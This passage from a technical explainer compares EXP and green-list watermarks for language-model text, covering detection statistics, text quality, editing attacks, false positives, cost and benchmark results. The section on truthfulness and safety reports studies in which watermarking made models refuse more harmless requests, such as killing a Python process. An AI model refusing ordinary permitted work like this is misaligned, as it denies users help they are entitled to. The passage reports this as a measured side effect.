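For a text with 200 scored tokens, 130 of them green, and γ = 0.5, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z is 4.24. The earlier EXP text with a total score of 260 has the same z, and the normal approximation gave it a p-value of one in 90,000 instead of the exact one in 21,000. For the green list, the exact binomial p-value is one in 75,000, so the normal approximation is much more accurate. Each green token adds exactly 1 to the count, so no single token can dominate it. With a short green list, such as γ = 0.1, the count is less symmetric and the exact binomial test matters more.

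As with EXP, the strength of the signal depends on how spread out the model's probabilities are. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this by "spike entropy", which is

Σ p_v/(1 + m p_v), where m = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1)/(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" proves that the expected share of green tokens is at least the average spike entropy times γe^δ/(1 + γ(e^δ − 1)). With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the weather sentence has a spike entropy of 0.78 and the multiplier is 0.88, so the expected share is at least 69%. The true share is 76%.

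They tested these settings on 500 continuations of news articles by OPT-1.3B, each about 200 tokens long. On average, 159.5 tokens per text were green. With a threshold of z = 4, a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the detector flagged 98.4% of the texts, including all 375 with the highest spike entropy. In a typical failure, the model had reproduced a memorised sports interview, which left almost no token choices for the watermark to influence. OPT-1.3B's unpredictable text makes these results better than they would be for more predictable text, as it did in the early tests of EXP-Edit.

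### What each scheme optimises

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) explains why the two schemes behave so differently by treating a watermark as an optimisation problem. The key gives each token v a value g_v, and the sampler chooses probabilities q_v that maximise the average value Σ q_v g_v without distorting the model too much.

One way to limit the distortion is to charge for every departure from the model's probabilities. The sampler then maximises

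Σ q_v g_v − (1/δ) Σ q_v ln(q_v/p_v),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_v to zero gives

ln q_v = ln p_v + δ g_v + constant.

If g_v is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, this is the green-list rule. No other rule produces more green tokens for the same divergence at each step.

The other way is to require only that the probabilities are right on average over keys. With Gumbel-distributed values, the best rule is then the exponential race. Because the requirement applies only to the average, the sampler can put all its probability on one token for any given key, and the paper proves that an optimal rule of this kind always does so. This is why plain EXP repeats its answers. A green list never puts all its probability on one token at a finite δ.

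This also affects how a provider can adjust the strength. A green list has δ and γ. Plain EXP has no setting of its own, but the paper derives a stronger version that picks the largest

G_v + ln(p_v)/(1 + δ).

Dividing ln p_v by 1 + δ is the same as multiplying the temperature by 1 + δ. At δ = 1, the weather words get probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. EXP can therefore also gain signal by explicitly sampling at a higher temperature. Adding fresh noise, as in the Gaussian copula, weakens the watermark without changing the probabilities.

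### A colour against a continuous score

A token's colour is either green or red, while its keyed value r can be anything between 0 and 1, so EXP tokens usually carry more evidence. With two equally likely words, r carries 0.19 nats on average, while the colour carries 0.07 nats at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and 0.13 nats even under the hard rule. For the weather words, r carries 0.35 nats and the colour carries 0.14.

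The gap widens when the model has many options. A green token contributes at most ln(1/γ) nats of evidence, because unmarked text produces one with probability γ. At γ = 0.5 this limit is 0.69 nats, however large δ is, while an EXP token contributes 1.40 nats on average when ten words are equally likely. A shorter green list raises the limit, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that γ = 0.1 gave one of the best trade-offs between the z-score and text quality.

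These differences affect how many tokens each scheme needs to detect 90% of texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If every position offers the three weather words, EXP needs 42 tokens and the green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 needs about 66. With two equally likely words at every position, EXP needs 93 and the green list about 128. *Prevalence Bounds* also finds the green list slightly weaker on edited text, although its guarantees for the two schemes are of the same order. The hardest case for both schemes is a choice between one likely token and one unlikely token.

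### Buying signal in predictable text

In text with few choices, a green list can do something that EXP cannot. It can create a choice by making an unlikely token likely. Suppose every position has one token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01. With γ = 0.5, and the same detection target as before, the calculation gives:

| Watermark | How often the rarer token appears | Tokens needed |
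| --- | --- | --- |
| EXP | 1.0% | 8,700 |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2.3% | 16,500 |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 4.7% | 2,700 |
| Green list, δ = 4 | 9.4% | 600 |

At δ = 2, the green list needs more text for detection than EXP and also distorts the rarer token's frequency more. At δ = 4, it needs about a fifteenth of the text that EXP needs, but the rarer token appears nine times as often as it should. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the token. Readers will hardly care if it is a synonym, but if it is a wrong digit in a date or a wrong variable in a program, the green list raises the error rate from 1% to 9%, while EXP leaves it at 1%.

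The green list also works at temperature zero, where EXP has no signal. If only "overcast" is green, its weight rises from 0.30 to 2.22, above the 0.50 for "grey", so a model that always picks the top token outputs "overcast". This may be the strongest reason to choose a green list for services that run their models without randomness.

Several variants are designed to limit the damage. SWEET, a version for code, boosts green tokens only where the entropy exceeds a threshold, so its detector needs a language model to find those positions again. MorphMark weakens the boost when the green tokens have little probability before it is applied.

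DiPMark leaves the model's token distribution unchanged when averaged over keys. It lays the tokens along a line in an order set by the key, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then deletes a stretch at one end and doubles the probability in an equally long stretch at the other. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so whatever a token loses under one order it gains under the other. A green-list watermark can therefore be unbiased, but it then can't use bias to strengthen the signal in predictable text.

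### Variety, editing and false positives

Green-list watermarking samples tokens with fresh random numbers, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. In the weather sentence, two answers under the same key agree 51% of the time on average, compared with 38% without a watermark and 100% with plain EXP. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also say that the added randomness reduces repetition.

The comparison is closer for variants of EXP that give more varied answers. When two words are equally likely, both the green list with δ = 2 and the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.84 need about 128 tokens for detection. Answers agree 65% of the time under the green list and 75% under the copula. The green list does well here partly because equal probabilities are its easiest case. By symmetry, neither word's probability changes on average.

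Random edits damage colours and keyed values at the same rate, since both depend on a window of preceding tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analyse a harsher case with a one-token window. An attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000 green ones, so that each change turns both the new token and the next one red. The text still has 600 green tokens and a z-score of 6.3. An attacker without the key turns only about half of the 400 affected tokens red, and the z-score stays near 19.

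Zhao and colleagues' fixed green list resists editing best, because changing a token affects only that token's colour. But an attacker has to learn only one list, and the same words are green in every text. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that the fixed list violated the assumptions of the statistical test and often led to degenerate text, so they left it out of their experiments.

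With one-token windows, neither EXP nor green-list watermarks have a clear advantage in false positives. At a stated false-positive rate of 1%, Dao and colleagues classed between 5.9% and 14.7% of green-list keys as bad, depending on the corpus, which is close to the range for EXP. A four-token window helped the green list as much as it helped EXP.

### Computing cost

Shuffling the whole vocabulary for every token is slow. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) instead use a keyed random number to set each token's colour separately. The green list then contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary only on average, but the z-test remains valid. In their experiments, detection accuracy was practically unchanged, and the watermark added less than 1% to generation time.

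EXP slows generation about as little as green-list watermarks do. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal adds 0.07 milliseconds per token, or at most 0.3% of generation time, because it computes keyed values only for the roughly 200 tokens that survive truncation. Both EXP and green-list detectors work without the language model.

### Why comparisons often mislead

A researcher can make either EXP or green-list watermarks appear better by choosing the settings. A green-list watermark with δ = 4 is detected more often than one with δ = 1 but produces worse text, so a detection rate means little without a measure of text quality. A fair comparison also uses the same model, temperature, text length and false-positive rate for both methods.

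Dao and colleagues report that the detector caught 99.8% of green-list texts and 98.6% of EXP texts at 1,000 tokens. But OPT-1.3B wrote the green-list texts and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the EXP texts, so the difference is weak evidence that green-list watermarks are easier to detect. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B for every scheme, their stricter cutoff, meant to guard against bad keys, reduced detection only slightly at that length for each scheme.

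Early benchmarks dealt with the problem in different ways. *WaterBench* (2023) tuned each watermark to the same strength, then compared text quality. *Mark My Words*, by Piet and colleagues (2023), compared how many tokens each scheme needed for detection, along with quality and resistance to tampering. It favoured green lists, on the grounds that changing the probabilities slightly did not noticeably affect the text. More recent experiments favour EXP when quality is held fixed.

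### Head-to-head experiments

Fernandez and colleagues at Meta had models rewrite existing texts while adding a watermark. In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrote 100 passages of about 200 tokens from novels by Charles Dickens. All schemes used a two-token window. The researchers tested the green list with a δ of 1, 2 or 4, and varied only temperature and truncation for EXP. To measure quality, they used another model, Mistral-7B, to calculate how natural each rewritten passage was given the original. EXP had the best combinations of quality and detection, followed by MorphMark and SynthID-Text.

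Which watermark performs better depends on how the model generates text. Beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most promising, improved the green list and its relatives considerably. It doesn't work with EXP, because EXP produces only one continuation per key. Rewriting suits EXP better. A second attempt would produce the same text, but a service usually rewrites each passage only once.

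EXP also came out ahead on code, in a test with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,138 short Python problems. As the green list's strength increased, the share of working programs fell more steeply than with EXP. But no scheme did well on both counts:

| Temperature with EXP | Programs that pass their tests | Working programs detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
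| 1.4 | 71% | 29% |

Detection was even harder with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. At least 90% of its programs worked at all three temperatures, but the detector found almost none of the watermarked ones.

*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* compares schemes on variety as well as quality. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to generate 200-token answers to 1,000 ELI5 questions, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a four-token window. They adjusted each scheme until it detected 95% of the answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, then measured quality with perplexity and variety with Self-BLEU. At this detection rate, EXP was among the schemes with the best quality and the least variety. Schemes that limit the distortion at every step, such as the green list, kept more variety but lost more quality.

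The comparison put EXP at a disadvantage by using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for detection, which checks for any kind of deviation between the keyed values and their expected distribution, instead of adding up the scores. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure because it favors predictable text whether or not people would prefer it. Still, the two studies used different models, tasks and detectors, and in both, EXP gave better text for the same detection rate.

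### Truthfulness, safety and refusals

Perplexity may not reflect changes that matter to users. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested how both families of watermark affected the truthfulness, safety and helpfulness of answers. They used four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, sampled at a temperature of 1, and three larger models as a further check. Both watermarks lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the green-list watermark lowered them more.

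The watermarks' effects on safety differed between models. Phi-3-Mini refused far more harmless requests, such as questions about how to kill a Python process. Its refusal rate rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with EXP. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe answers increased by 1.2% with the green list and 3.9% with EXP.

Such shifts are unsurprising for the green list, because the key assigns colors without regard to meaning, so the words that open a refusal can be red and those that open a harmful answer green. The EXP results are harder to explain, because EXP leaves the model's output distribution unchanged when averaged over keys. Verma and colleagues suggest that limiting the randomness changes the path an answer takes.

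A simpler explanation is that, with a short window, the first word of every answer depends on the same keyed values. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.3 for each of a thousand borderline requests. With ordinary sampling, it refuses about 300. With EXP, it refuses all of them under 30% of keys and none under the rest. With a green list at δ = 2, it refuses 76%, 30% or 5% of them, depending on the colours of the two possible opening words. Real requests have different probabilities, which weakens the effect, but one key can still shift a benchmark score in either direction.

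Sander and colleagues' results for TextSeal fit this explanation. Across 12 benchmarks at a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 70.6% both with and without the watermark. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the watermark lowered the score from 97.0% to 93.3%. Every program that failed only with the watermark was missing an import statement at the top. Repeating some of the benchmarks with other keys and random seeds produced differences of similar size, so the loss appears to come from the particular key. A provider should therefore test its own key for this problem or leave the first few tokens unmarked.

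In the same team's largest test, human annotators showed little preference between watermarked and unwatermarked text. They compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, generated by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unwatermarked one in 620, and the remaining 79% were ties.

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues generate two to four watermarked answers and let a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, choose the best. With four answers, all four models were about as truthful as before or more so. Plain EXP can produce only one answer, so the researchers used a random draw like GumbelSoft's, which does not preserve the model's exact probabilities.

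Choosing between two answers hardly affected detection. On Llama-3.1-8B, at a 5.9% false-positive rate, the share of watermarked texts the detector missed went from 6.5% to 6.4% for the green list and from 2.5% to 3.3% for EXP.

The remedy requires generating two to four times as much text, and it succeeds partly because the marked model got several attempts while the unmarked model got only one. Using a reward model to choose among several unmarked answers would probably have improved the results too, so the recovered scores aren't proof that the watermark's effect has gone.

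### The two schemes side by side

The green-list figures in this table use γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 unless stated otherwise. Text lengths are those needed for 90% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Plain EXP | Green list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the key changes | The random numbers | The probabilities |
| "Grey", "overcast" and "wet", averaged over keys | 50%, 30%, 20% | 46%, 31%, 23% |
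| Ways to strengthen the signal | Higher temperature | Larger δ, smaller γ |
| Two answers choose the same weather word | 100% | 51% |
| Exact test | Gamma | Binomial |
| Evidence per token, weather words | 0.35 nats | 0.14 nats |
| Tokens needed, weather words | 42 | 66 |
| Tokens needed, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 | 8,700 | 16,500, or 600 at δ = 4 |
| Signal at temperature zero | None | Yes |
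| Scores surviving 10% replacement, three-token window | 66% | 66% |
| Bad keys, one-token window | 4.6–14.7% | 5.9–14.7% |
| Added generation time | At most 0.3% (TextSeal) | Under 1% (Ceppi and Sanchez) |
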